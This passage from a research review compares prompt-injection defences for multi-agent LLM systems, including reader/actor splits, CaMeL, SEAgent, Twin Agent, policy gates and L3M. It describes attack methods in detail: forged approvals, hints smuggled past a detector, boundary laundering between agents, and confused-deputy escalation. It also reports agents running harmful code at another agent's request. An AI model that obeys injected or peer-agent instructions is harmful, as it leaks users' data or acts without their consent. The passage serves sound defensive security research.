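*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between a split system and a single agent. It uses attacks from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge in which entrants tried to make an email assistant send a message its user hadn't requested. The challenge drew 461,640 submissions. Filtering left 41,173 successful ones, and removing duplicates left 22,899.

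Cheng and Tsao ran all 22,899 attacks against a single agent on OpenClaw, using OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The agent could both read and send emails. It resisted 97.2 per cent of the attacks without any added defence, but 649 succeeded. The researchers then tried these 649 on three other designs.

In the split design, the reader sees the raw emails and has one tool, which stores a summary. The actor can fetch the summary, send email and store a result, but it never sees the original messages. OpenClaw itself enforces the division, so the reader can't send mail even if an attacker has misled it.

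The other change made the agent fill in named fields for the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and any action items, instead of writing a free-text summary. Cheng and Tsao tested this structured output on a single agent, the split with free text, and both changes together.

| User's task or attacker's goal | Attacks | Succeeded against one agent with structured output | Succeeded against two agents with free text | Succeeded against two agents with structured output |
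|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Summary of 2 emails | 149 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Summary of 10 emails | 211 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer based on retrieved emails | 116 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Theft of a budget figure | 173 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 649 | 92 (14.18%) | 2 (0.31%) | 0 (0%) |

Cheng and Tsao selected only attacks that had succeeded against the plain single agent, so their success rate against it is 100 per cent. On the full set of attacks, the rate was 2.83 per cent.

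Chance could also explain part of the improvement because of how the attacks were selected. Language models' responses vary, so an attack that works once in five attempts could enter the pool by luck and then fail on the next try against any design. Cheng and Tsao don't report running the plain single agent again, which would have shown how many of the 649 attacks work reliably. Comparing the two designs with structured output avoids most of this problem, because both faced the attacks for the first time. In that comparison, one agent failed 92 times and two agents never failed, which is strong evidence that the split helped against these attacks.

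The evidence that structured output adds protection beyond the split is much weaker. The difference was two successful attacks in 649, which could easily be chance. Even with no successes in 649 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.5 per cent.

Cheng and Tsao also estimate that, across the full set of attacks, the success rate against the two agents with free text is 0.009 per cent. This assumes that the 22,250 attacks that failed against the single agent would also fail against the pair. They didn't test that, and an instruction that looks suspicious in a stranger's email might look more ordinary in another agent's summary.

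In the full design, 63.7 per cent of the injections still leaked into the reader's summaries. A small program checked each summary for email addresses, fragments of tool commands and common attack phrases, but it recorded matches without blocking them. The actor therefore received the leaked material, but didn't act on it. Its failure to act depended on the model's judgement, although Cheng and Tsao describe the defence as structural. The reader has no sending tool, which guarantees only that it can't send mail directly.

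The entrants wrote their attacks for a single assistant, and Cheng and Tsao acknowledge that they didn't test attacks designed to survive a summary and a handover. They also didn't measure whether the pair of assistants remained useful. In the summary tasks, the user wants no email sent, so a system that never sent anything would also score 0 per cent. This matters because, according to *Twin Agent* (2026), separating untrusted material from privileged actions can make agents much less useful. Cheng and Tsao both work at Trend Micro, which sells security products.

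### Attacks written for several agents

Other researchers have had much more success attacking systems with several agents. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that in a test system of six agents, attacks carried in messages between agents succeeded 31 per cent of the time. Attacks that cascaded from one agent through the system succeeded 28 per cent of the time.

The rate of 31 per cent is 100 times the 0.31 per cent for Cheng and Tsao's two agents with free text. The whole gap can't be attributed to the design of the attacks, because the models, tools and agents also differed. But the gap is a good reason not to expect a rate as low as 0.31 per cent when attackers have studied the split.

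In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested a system that already had divided roles and access control. An orchestrator passes questions to a database agent and messages to a notification agent, which can send email. The database agent can open private records only when the user is allowed to see them, so an outsider can't get them just by asking.

The researchers created attacks that take effect when a privileged user asks a harmless question. The attacker didn't need inside knowledge of how the system worked. The researchers ran 3,000 trials on each of five models and counted an attack as successful only if the private data reached the attacker's address. Every model except Claude Sonnet 4 was vulnerable to at least one version of the attack.

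The access control worked as intended and never let an unprivileged user open the records, but nothing limited where the data could go afterwards. The database agent could read both untrusted text and private data, the notification agent could send messages outside the system, and the orchestrator connected the two. Restricting the notification agent to approved addresses would have stopped these leaks, even if the attacker had misled every model in the system.

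Agents may also trust other agents more than they should. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested ran a harmful program when another agent requested it. The 100 per cent figure is the share of models that complied, so it doesn't show how often each model would do so.

### The confused deputy

A less privileged program can sometimes get a more privileged one to misuse its legitimate permissions. Hardy called this the confused deputy problem in 1988. On an Android phone, for example, an app without permission to see the user's location might get the location through the settings app. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the first app lacks permission but has authority.

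*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, where one message contains a request for payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user only authorised reading. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can check who is calling, but it can't detect that a stranger's email prompted the call. "Bounded Agents" would have the finance agent inherit the read-only limit.

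The weaker agent may also be able to create its own deputy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a variant in which an agent launches another agent to take an action it can't take itself. In OpenCode, the main agent can similarly have the Explore sub-agent read a secret settings file.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, demonstrated the problem in a simulated home. The user had installed a search agent from an unverified source. The agent had no access to the locks, but it could send messages to a trusted agent that did. When the search agent asked the lock agent to open the front door, the lock agent opened it. An honest search agent could cause the same result after reading a planted instruction. These were case studies, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

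To stop such attacks, Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, which uses mandatory access control. Software outside the agents checks every tool call against fixed rules, whatever the agents decide. It records which users, agents, tools and databases have passed information to one another, and each tool has labels for properties such as how sensitive its actions are. One rule blocks any chain that starts with an unverified agent and ends in a tool of more than low sensitivity, however many trusted agents are in between. In the simulated home, this rule kept the door locked.

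The team also compared three designs on a large set of attacks. One was a single agent with no defence. Another was IsolateGPT, an existing design in which a central model, the hub, makes a plan and gives parts of it to isolated models called spokes, each with its own tool. The last was an agent with SEAgent's rules. In the hardest tests, the harmful instructions were in a database that the agent searched for background material. The attack success rates were:

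| Type of harm | Single agent | IsolateGPT, instructions reach hub | IsolateGPT, instructions reach spoke | SEAgent rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Financial | 49.67% | 51.06% | 3.27% | 0% |
| Physical | 80.00% | 54.55% | 4.71% | 0% |
| Data security | 58.29% | 42.98% | 5.88% | 0% |

IsolateGPT's protection depended on whether the planted text reached a spoke or the hub, which writes the plan. Attacks on spokes rarely worked, because a spoke that uses a tool outside the plan triggers an alarm. The few that succeeded exploited temporary spokes, whose permissions the system didn't check properly. The hub has no such restriction on its tool use, and in the financial tests an attacker who reached it did about as well as against a single agent.

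On AgentDojo, the benchmark that Muruaga also used, attacks succeeded 39.14 per cent of the time against the single agent, 0.82 per cent against IsolateGPT and never against SEAgent. Isolation can therefore work nearly as well as explicit rules when attacks come through the route it was designed to guard. Ji and colleagues also got CaMeL, which separates planning from the reading of untrusted text, to accept a false identity.

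The rules behind SEAgent's perfect score may also block a lot of legitimate work. One rule blocks every chain from unfiltered outside material to a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. If sending mail is labeled moderately or highly sensitive, an assistant could read a stranger's question but not reply. Users can permit exceptions, but these would also weaken the protection.

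Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on a different benchmark, API-Bank, where SEAgent blocked only two legitimate tasks. Both involved reading Wikipedia before taking a more sensitive action, the kind of sequence the rule targets. The low number of false alarms suggests that API-Bank contains few such tasks. On tasks with two tools, IsolateGPT wrongly flagged 18.31 per cent and took more than three times as long as the single agent. The team also ran SEAgent with groups of agents on travel and mortgage tasks, but without enforcing the rules, so those tests don't show how much legitimate group work the rules would block.

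### A policy gate between the model and the computer

Controls can also apply to a finished action, whatever led the agent to propose it. The independent researcher Qishuai Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a system that divides the work among four roles:

- A planner drafts the action.
- A policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks a person.
- An executor runs it after checking the approval.
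- An auditor reviews the log on a schedule and reports unresolved items.

The gate and the executor are fixed code. The gate applies a file of 17 rules and makes the same decision about an action whichever model proposed it. The planner is meant to be a language model, but the benchmark started with drafted actions, so it didn't test a model's planning. Jing doesn't make clear whether the auditor uses a model. Either way, the auditor works from the log, so it can't prevent an action.

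An approval applies only to the exact bytes that the executor will run. The gate records a digest of the file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and the executor recalculates it before running the file. Each approval expires after one use. Jing added both checks because, in tests of an earlier version, two of seven attempts to alter a file after approval succeeded in deleting a decoy. After the fix, none of the seven ran.

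The benchmark has 313 cases, including ordinary work, openly dangerous commands, disguised attacks, altered approvals and deliberate faults. The main measure uses 117 disguised attacks that could actually run:

| Design | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|
| Direct execution | 98.3% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 30.8% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

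The drop from 30.8 to 7.7 per cent comes entirely from the sandbox. Many of the disguised attacks named a forbidden file in a way the gate's rules didn't recognise. The sandbox can block these because it acts on the file itself, much as Codex's sandbox stopped deletions that its command filter missed.

The final figure of 7.7 per cent comes from a simulation of the sandbox's behaviour. When Jing ran 94 of the attacks on the real system, 66 gave a usable test of the sandbox, and five of those (7.6 per cent) had an effect. The close match is partly luck, because the simulation had predicted success for five attacks, none of which worked. One of the attacks that did work deleted a file outside the agent's workspace, on another drive, without triggering any refusal. Turning off the sandbox gave better evidence than the simulation that it matters, because 45 of 88 attacks changed from refused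 to executed and none changed the other way.

The complete system refused six of 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1 per cent. The gate had approved all six, but the sandbox allowed writing in a smaller area than the gate did. Making the two areas match might recover some of these tasks. Jing also reports that the complete system wrongly allowed 23.0 per cent of dangerous actions, which is consistent with 17 of the 74 openly dangerous commands. This figure is pessimistic because it counts requests for human approval as permission.

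Jing also gave three models written instructions to seek approval before doing anything dangerous, with no gate to enforce them. Claude Opus 5 let through 89.8 per cent of the disguised attacks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 94.9 per cent and GPT-6 Astra all of them. As before, some of the counted failures were requests for confirmation, so the models would have done better with a person available to answer.

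Jing didn't consider agents that collude. The benchmark also doesn't test whether one language model can restrain another, because the party that blocks an action is always a program or a person.

### More agents or firmer limits

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tests different enforced limits on the same agents. In the system, a supervisor passes tasks along in a fixed order, a researcher gathers information, a validator approves or rejects the action, and an executor carries it out on a database of emails. The researcher and the validator use a language model, while the supervisor is fixed code.

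In one attack, the attacker already controlled the validator and used it to forge approvals. Without further checks, every unsafe task went ahead, even though four units had handled each one. The team then required a signed approval and added a policy check, a separate program that compares the proposed action and the data it needs with a list of what is allowed. With these in place, no unsafe task went ahead, although the validator was still forging approvals.

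The policy check was responsible for this result, since it stopped every attack on its own. A signature can prove where an approval came from, but it stopped no attacks by itself because the attacker held the secret key and could sign harmful approvals.

The 100 per cent and 0 per cent results follow closely from the design. The attack replaces the validator instead of persuading it, and the main version of the policy used the same labels that decided which of the 60 tasks were unsafe. A second policy without access to those labels gave the same result, but the same team wrote it. The experiment shows that a fixed check can contain a corrupted validator when the policy is right, but not how hard it would be to write such a policy for a company's everyday work.

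In another attack, the researcher retrieved a document that falsely claimed the action already had approval. An honest validator approved none of the unsafe tasks, even without the policy check, but the false claims also led it to reject 59.3 per cent of the safe tasks. In the version with the policy check, adding another model to remove such claims before the validator read them cut wrongful rejections from 49.1 to 7.4 per cent. The validator then approved 4.2 per cent of the unsafe tasks, but the policy check stopped all of them.

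Across these experiments, most of the measured protection came from enforced limits. In Jing's tests, the attack success rate fell by 90.6 percentage points with no second language model involved in any decision. With SEAgent's rules, the attack success rate was 0 per cent on benchmarks built for single agents. IsolateGPT's hub is the closest test of extra models without an effective limit at the point of attack, and its attack success rate ranged from about 1 percentage point higher than a single agent's to 25 points lower.

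Cheng and Tsao's experiment can't fully separate the effect of adding a second agent from the effect of restricting tools, because it introduced both changes together. A test with two agents that could each read the raw mail and send messages would show what the extra agent contributes on its own. In the experiment, 63.7 per cent of injections leaked into the reading agent's summaries, which suggests that this agent would often have been at risk of using the sending tool if it had kept it.

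The number of agents still matters when a job requires both reading and acting. A single assistant that answers strangers' mail needs a tool for sending replies. If a second agent sends the replies, the agent that reads the mail can do without that tool. The sending agent still needs limits of its own, such as a list of permitted recipients.

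## Experiments on getting work done across the boundary

A unit that is allowed to act but not to see untrusted material often lacks the facts it needs to act well. Suppose a programmer updates an outside package and asks an agent to get the project's tests passing again. The agent runs the tests, and the package prints an error saying that its function `parse_date` now needs a time zone. Anyone who reads the error can quickly fix the problem. But the package's author wrote that message, and could just as easily have made the package falsely report that the installation is damaged and that running a certain script will repair it.

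An agent that can run commands might run the script if it reads the output, but has to guess what went wrong if it doesn't.

Cheng and Tsao didn't measure whether their pair of email agents remained useful. The rules in "Bounded Agents" don't withhold any information from the agent, but they still lowered its task completion by 9 to 14 percentage points. Some researchers accept such losses in exchange for security. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a group whose designs deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks. The size of the loss depends mainly on what information the design lets the acting unit receive.

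### Labels instead of text

In the dual-model pattern, a privileged language model can use tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed it for assistants that handle requests such as adding the action items from Julia's latest email to a to-do list. The privileged model works with labels. Ordinary software holds the text behind each label and, as *Twin Agent* explains, inserts it only when an action runs. Julia's email might go through these steps:

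1. The privileged model asks for the latest email from Julia. The software fetches it and returns only the label `email-1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a list of the action items in `email-1`. The quarantined model writes the list, and the software stores it as `items-1`.
3. The privileged model asks the software to add `items-1` to the to-do list, and the software copies the text there.

If the email also contains an order to delete the whole mailbox, that order may end up on the to-do list, but the model that can delete mail never reads it.

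In the coding task, the privileged model would see only the label `error-1`. It could show the error to the programmer, but it couldn't determine which line to change. It could also have the quarantined model write a fix and install it unread, but the project would then run code from a model that may have followed the attacker's instructions. Labels suit jobs whose steps don't depend on the hidden text, unlike debugging.

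### A plan written before the data arrives

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. It keeps the two models and adds a plan and an interpreter. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after seeing very little progress towards a robust solution in two and a half years.

The privileged model uses the user's request and the tool descriptions to write the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, before either model has read any untrusted data. An interpreter then runs the program and records where each value came from. According to TechSpot, the interpreter can block an action that involves a sensitive value or ask the user to confirm it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes a short function that runs before each tool call, checks the tool, its input data and the origins of that data, and then allows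 or refuses the call.

The plan and the checks protect against different attacks. The plan provides what *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls control-flow integrity, which means that the agent can only take steps from a plan based on trusted information. Untrusted data can still select a branch already in the plan. For example, if the plan sends large invoices to a manager and files small ones, an attacker can change the amount on an invoice to avoid the manager, but can't add a payment to the plan.

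The checks deal with attacks on the data. If the plan is to email some notes to an address listed in a document, somebody who edits the document can redirect the notes without changing any step of the plan. A policy could block private data from being sent to anyone who has no right to read it.

These protections have gaps. *CaMeLoT* points out that a policy checks one tool call at a time, so it can't easily express a requirement about the whole run, such as that the agent must eventually reply. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss two more gaps that other researchers found. CaMeL retries after a failure, and a series of failures can reveal something about the hidden data. The interpreter can also lose track of where a value came from. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to false and changes it to true only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is absent, `urgent` can keep its trusted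 label even though its value depends on the email.

For the coding task, the larger difficulty is that the plan must contain the response to an error before anyone has seen it. The plan could include branches for common errors, such as a missing package, but it would be unlikely to cover a new rule about time zones. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of the failed tasks in their tests to plans that couldn't adapt. They also had to describe the exact format of every tool's output in advance, because the privileged model writes code to process output it never receives. In some runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or period instead, and the plan continued with the wrong data.

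*Twin Agent* gives CaMeL's first published completion rate as about 35 per cent. In the paper's own test on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, CaMeL completed 30.9 per cent of tasks and no attack succeeded. The researchers attribute the lower figure to their cutting the number of attempts from ten to three to save computing time. The same model without any defence completed 61.9 per cent, so by either figure CaMeL reduced the number of completed tasks by close to half.

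### Short hints

Twin Agent itself lets a little text across the boundary. Its Explore Agent reads everything, but its commands never run. Its Safe Agent acts without seeing the untrusted material, and can receive a short hint from the Explore Agent before each step. The Explore Agent also reads a record of what the Safe Agent has done so far, so a hint needs to contain only what is missing for the next step. In the coding task, it could be "parse_date now needs a time zone argument", which is 41 characters long.

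An instruction to run a malicious script could be as short as a useful hint, so a length limit can't by itself separate good hints from bad ones. The design assumes that informing a strong language model takes little text but persuading it to do harm takes a lot. A detector, which is another prompt to a language model, also blocks hints that look suspicious, and the Safe Agent gets a reminder to treat hints as information rather than orders. The researchers acknowledge that these measures don't provide a formal guarantee.

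The experiments tested the design on three benchmarks. SWE-bench contains real bugs from public software projects, and the experiments used 232 of them. Each bug report included an attack that told the agent to write a secret code into a new file or delete an existing file. In AgentDojo and DecodingTrust-Agent, the attacks were in tool output. DecodingTrust-Agent supplied 60 tasks in finance and customer management. Hints could be up to 200 characters long on AgentDojo and 100 on the other two.

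| Benchmark and model | Design | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Strict split | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 95.0% | 3.3% |
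| DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Undefended | 96.7% | 26.7% |
| | Twin Agent | 93.3% | 3.3% |

The strict split's score of zero is less informative than it looks because that design let nothing across the boundary, not even a label, so the acting agent had to repair a bug without the report that described it. The researchers also never ran the strict split and CaMeL on the same benchmark, so their scores in the table can't be used to rank them.

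The SWE-bench test also does not cover the time-zone problem. The Safe Agent was barred only from reading the bug report. Both agents could read the output of every command, so a malicious package could have passed text directly to the Safe Agent through an error message. AgentDojo comes closer to covering this problem because the tool output itself was untrusted.

On AgentDojo, Twin Agent's completion rate corresponds to 61 of 97 tasks, against 60 for the undefended agent. Completion fell from 90.5 to 66.7 per cent in the workplace-chat tasks but rose in the other three groups. Each group has 40 tasks or fewer, so chance could account for much of this. On DecodingTrust-Agent with GPT-5.2, the attack success rate fell from 10.0 to 3.3 per cent, or from six successful attacks to two.

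The researchers also attacked the design using knowledge of how it worked. They used an automated method to write hints that might persuade the Safe Agent, and added an instruction to the bug report telling the Explore Agent to copy one word for word. The Explore Agent did so every time. Malicious hints got past the detector at least once in 57 of the 232 tasks. In 11 of those 57, the Safe Agent carried out the attack, a success rate of 4.7 per cent across all 232 tasks.

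When the researchers repeated those 11 tasks five times each, none of the attacks succeeded, which suggests that the failures were partly random. The risk remains, because an attacker can file more than one bug report. If each report had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, 20 reports would give the attacker about a 62 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

The researchers also did not try an attack that spreads its message over many hints, because it would have cost too much to run. The character limit applies to each hint, so the Explore Agent could send 5,000 characters over 50 steps.

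Allowing longer hints raised both task completion and the success rate of attacks on the Safe Agent. The completion rates come from only 20 tasks, so they're better evidence that a tradeoff exists than of where to set the limit. With hints of 50 or 100 characters, the pair cost about twice as much to run as the single agent.

### When one CaMeL agent calls another

CaMeL's guarantee is about a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's original designers, found that a group of agents can lose it even if every member runs CaMeL. They built a group with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, and asked it to send Julie a summary of some job applicants on Slack, a workplace chat service. The attacker had left an instruction in the database to send the details to an outside email address. The attack worked like this:

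1. The orchestrator's privileged model wrote its plan: get the details from the database agent, have a quarantined model summarise them, and ask the notification agent to send the summary to Julie.
2. The database agent returned the details along with the attacker's instruction. No privileged model had read either.
3. The orchestrator's program pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent.
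4. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. Its privileged model therefore read the attacker's instruction, and wrote a plan that sent the summary to Julie and also to the outside address.

Each agent followed a plan based on what it had received as trusted input, so none broke its own guarantee. The attacker's text became trusted because one agent passed it to another as part of a request, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call boundary laundering.

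The agents ran without any of CaMeL's policies on tool calls. A list of approved recipients would have stopped the email, as well as the leaks that Naik and colleagues demonstrated. A policy based on the origin of data might not have stopped the email, because the notification agent's privileged model copied the applicants' details into its own program, where they would look like part of the user's request.

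Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that the problem is general for agents that call one another as tools. If an agent with a tool that returns untrusted data can call another agent, some user request will lead it to include the data in its instructions to that agent. If it can't, another agent must be able to call it, and the caller can receive the data in one answer and send it back in the next request. In both cases, an agent's plan comes to depend on untrusted text. The proof assumes that agents are flexible enough to combine their tools in these ways, and it shows only that some requests are unsafe.

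Individual CaMeL agents still offer some protection. Naik and colleagues' attack needed a database agent to open private records that its task didn't call for, and a CaMeL agent can't add that step to its plan. The attack failed in all five trials.

The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into an instruction and a set of hidden values. The orchestrator might write "Send a direct message to the recipient with the provided content" and attach the summary as a hidden value. The receiving agent's privileged model reads only the instruction. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and it preserves the record of each value's origin. This extends Willison's labels to the messages between agents. However, the interpreter still misses some origins, and multi-CaMeL so far covers only groups in which each agent takes requests from a single caller.

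To test it, the team divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent with no defence, 0.2 per cent when each agent ran CaMeL, and zero with multi-CaMeL. About nine of the 4,745 attacks succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL, all through boundary laundering. The attacks came from a benchmark for single agents, so the low figure doesn't show how often attacks aimed at the boundary would succeed.

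The team measured usefulness on 112 tasks about industrial equipment. Running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. The loss of usefulness may therefore shrink as models improve, though five models are weak evidence of a trend. CaMeL's measured benefit was also smallest for the strongest two. Without any defence, attacks succeeded 1.5 per cent of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against reading this as immunity, because adaptive attacks in large-scale tests have had some success against every leading model tested.

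### A build with fixed hand-offs

The acting unit loses much less when designers can say in advance exactly what it needs from the others. Building a program from its source code is often such a job. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe a system for running agents that splits a build into three stages with different rights:

| Stage | What it works on | Network access | Where its output goes |
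|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | A public list of required packages | Yes | A store of packages |
| Build | The private source code, read-only, and the packages | No | The finished program |
| Run | The finished program, read-only | No | One new folder |

Two agents split the stages between them. The builder can fetch packages, write source code and compile it, but can't run the result. The runner can run the program but can't change it or its source. A parent agent passes the program to the runner with a digest, like the one in Jing's approval gate, so the runner gets exactly the program the builder finished.

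A hidden instruction can mislead the builder into producing a malicious program. The program does nothing until the parent hands it over, and even then it has no network access and can write to only one folder. The digest proves that nobody altered the program in transit, but not that the program is harmless. Eisenach and colleagues also warn that compiling can itself execute code, so the build stage needs a sandbox that holds even if the builder is malicious.

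The stages make some ordinary repairs slower. If the build turns out to need another package, it can't reconnect to the internet to download one, because it has already read the private source. The plan counts as faulty, and somebody has to correct it.

Eisenach and colleagues also describe narrower hand-offs. An agent that sorts bug reports can have a temporary agent with no permissions read each report and answer a question about it with "yes", "no" or "unclear". An attacker who controls the report can then pass the first agent at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, bits per question if the timing of the answers carries no information, whereas a hint of 100 ordinary keyboard characters can carry more than 600 bits. The attacker can still cause a wrong answer, and a one-word answer would be little use to an agent that has to repair the bug.

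The same reasoning can limit leaks. Suppose an agent with private files and no network sends questions to an agent with web access and no private files. If the questions, padded to a fixed length, total $k$ bytes, at most $8k$ bits about the files can reach the outside world, however much the second agent sends. With 200 bytes, the limit is 1,600 bits, which is still enough to leak a password. This assumes the agents have no other way to signal to each other, and L3M doesn't yet enforce the limit.

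No experiment has attacked the staged build, but Eisenach and colleagues measured how limiting an agent's authority affects its performance, using Claude Opus 5 on 37 command-line tasks. L3M solved 41.7 per cent of the tasks within three attempts when the agent had a command line, and 27.0 per cent when it had only tools whose effects L3M could undo or had limited in advance. Claude Code, with its permission checks off, solved 59.5 per cent. Permissions explain the gap between the two L3M figures, but the gap between L3M and Claude Code also exists because L3M is newer and has not been tuned. Having another model review each command increased the number of model calls by about 85 per cent and made no clear difference to the number of tasks solved.

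### Use in agent products

When Chen and colleagues measured Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode in August 2026, none of them divided work in any of these ways. At least one smaller vendor, Archestra, has tried the idea. In *The Archestra Dual LLM Pattern*, Iskhakov (2025) reports that his company used the children's guessing game Guess Who? as the basis for its own version of the dual-model pattern. Eisenach and colleagues at Amazon have released L3M as open-source software.

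## Experiments on how errors spread between cooperating agents

Agents also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. In the earlier example, the email reader mistakes 3 April for 4 March and the sender repeats the wrong date. Splitting a job between agents limits what each one can do by mistake, but may also produce more mistakes. Hand-offs lose details, and an agent that builds on another's wrong result may have no way to check it.

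### A bound on errors in a divided job

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, works out how often a team fails when each of $n$ agents does one subtask. Each agent errs with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a single wrong result spoils the job. The team then fails with probability

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n \le np.$$

For five agents with an error rate of 0.05, this is $1-0.95^5$, or about 0.226. Now add a hub, an agent that sees every result before combining them and catches a share $d$ of the errors. Each subtask then leaves an uncaught error with probability $p(1-d)$, so

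$$P = 1-\big(1-p(1-d)\big)^n \le np(1-d).$$

A hub that catches 80 per cent of errors lowers the probability of failure to $1-0.99^5$, or about 0.049.

Banu divides these results by $p$ to get an amplification factor, which is about 4.5 without the hub and just under 1 with it. But this factor compares a job of five subtasks with a job of one. A single agent that did all five at the same error rate would also fail with probability 0.226, and the same review would lower that to 0.049. On these assumptions, the whole benefit comes from the review, and dividing the work makes no difference.

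The formula also assumes that the hub never spoils a correct result. If the hub introduced an error of its own in one job out of 20, the team would fail with probability 0.097, about twice as often as the formula predicts.

Hand-offs add overhead when each step depends on the one before. An agent that receives a summary can't learn more about the earlier work than the summary contains. Banu illustrates this with a bug fix in three steps, each of which uses 100 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. One agent needs 300 tokens. Three agents need 390, because each of the two hand-offs takes 25 tokens to communicate and 20 to reconstruct what the summary left out. The numbers are invented, but they support Banu's advice to keep strictly sequential work in one agent unless a hand-off adds a new ability, a new source of information or a different level of trust. Security splits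 like the one between reader and sender fall under the exception for trust.

### Teams and single agents on the same tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including financial research, web search and programming. The baseline was a single agent that did the whole task. There were four kinds of team:

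- Independent agents work apart, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the agents talk among themselves.

Every arrangement had the same prompts, tools and total computing budget, so each member of a team had a smaller budget than the single agent. The ratios of failure rates below follow from the average completion rates.

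| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Average turns | Failure rate relative to single agent | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Results for individual tasks differed widely from these averages. In financial research, centralised teams raised the completion rate from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. One agent could study regulatory news while others read company filings or assessed operations, and none had to wait for another's result.

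In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, the single agent had a completion rate of 56.8 per cent, and every kind of team did worse, with rates between 17.0 and 34.6 per cent. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team split recipe research, checking the inventory and crafting among three agents, although only the crafting was necessary.

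Using a team instead of a single agent tended to stop improving results once the single agent could complete about 45 per cent of the tasks. Kim and colleagues consider this their most robust finding. It suggests that many teams of capable agents will need a justification other than better results, such as security.

The study varied how agents coordinated, but not what they had permission to do. Every arrangement had the same tools, so adding agents was closer to replicating authority than to separating capabilities. The results are therefore evidence about the drawbacks of cooperation, but they can't show whether withholding tools from some agents would have limited the damage from their mistakes.

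### Two measures of error amplification

The figures of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams can't mean that teams fail many times as often as single agents. The single agents failed 53.4 per cent of the time, so even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often.

The study's task-level measure does compare failure rates, and Kim and colleagues report a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.3 for teams. The ratios in the table are somewhat lower, from 0.98 to 1.18, perhaps because averaging each task's ratio gives a different result from dividing the overall averages. Either way, the effect is small except for independent agents.

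Kim and colleagues derive the trace-level measure, which gives 17.2 and 4.4, from the text that agents produce as they work. It estimates how much extra computation coordination failures cause. A team could waste a lot of effort on mistakes, correct most of them and still complete nearly as many tasks as a single agent.

Even on that reading, 17.2 is hard to interpret. Independent agents exchange no messages, the study records no coordination failures among them, and they took only 58 per cent more turns than the single agent. Once the statistical model accounted for other features of the teams, the measure had no clear effect on success. Kim and colleagues attribute the differences in performance mainly to efficiency and overhead.

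Banu finds the two figures qualitatively consistent with the bound but warns against treating them as estimates of the bound's terms. The main tests used at most four agents, for which the bound on amplification is 4, so 17.2 must measure something else.

Kim and colleagues' counts of factual errors are better evidence that review helps. Teams whose members checked one another made on average 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors than the single agent, while independent agents made 4.6 per cent more. Orchestrators were especially good at keeping agents from overlooking facts established earlier. But in hybrid teams, which had the most communication channels between agents, 12.4 per cent of the work involved coordination failures such as misread messages, compared with 1.8 per cent in centralised teams.

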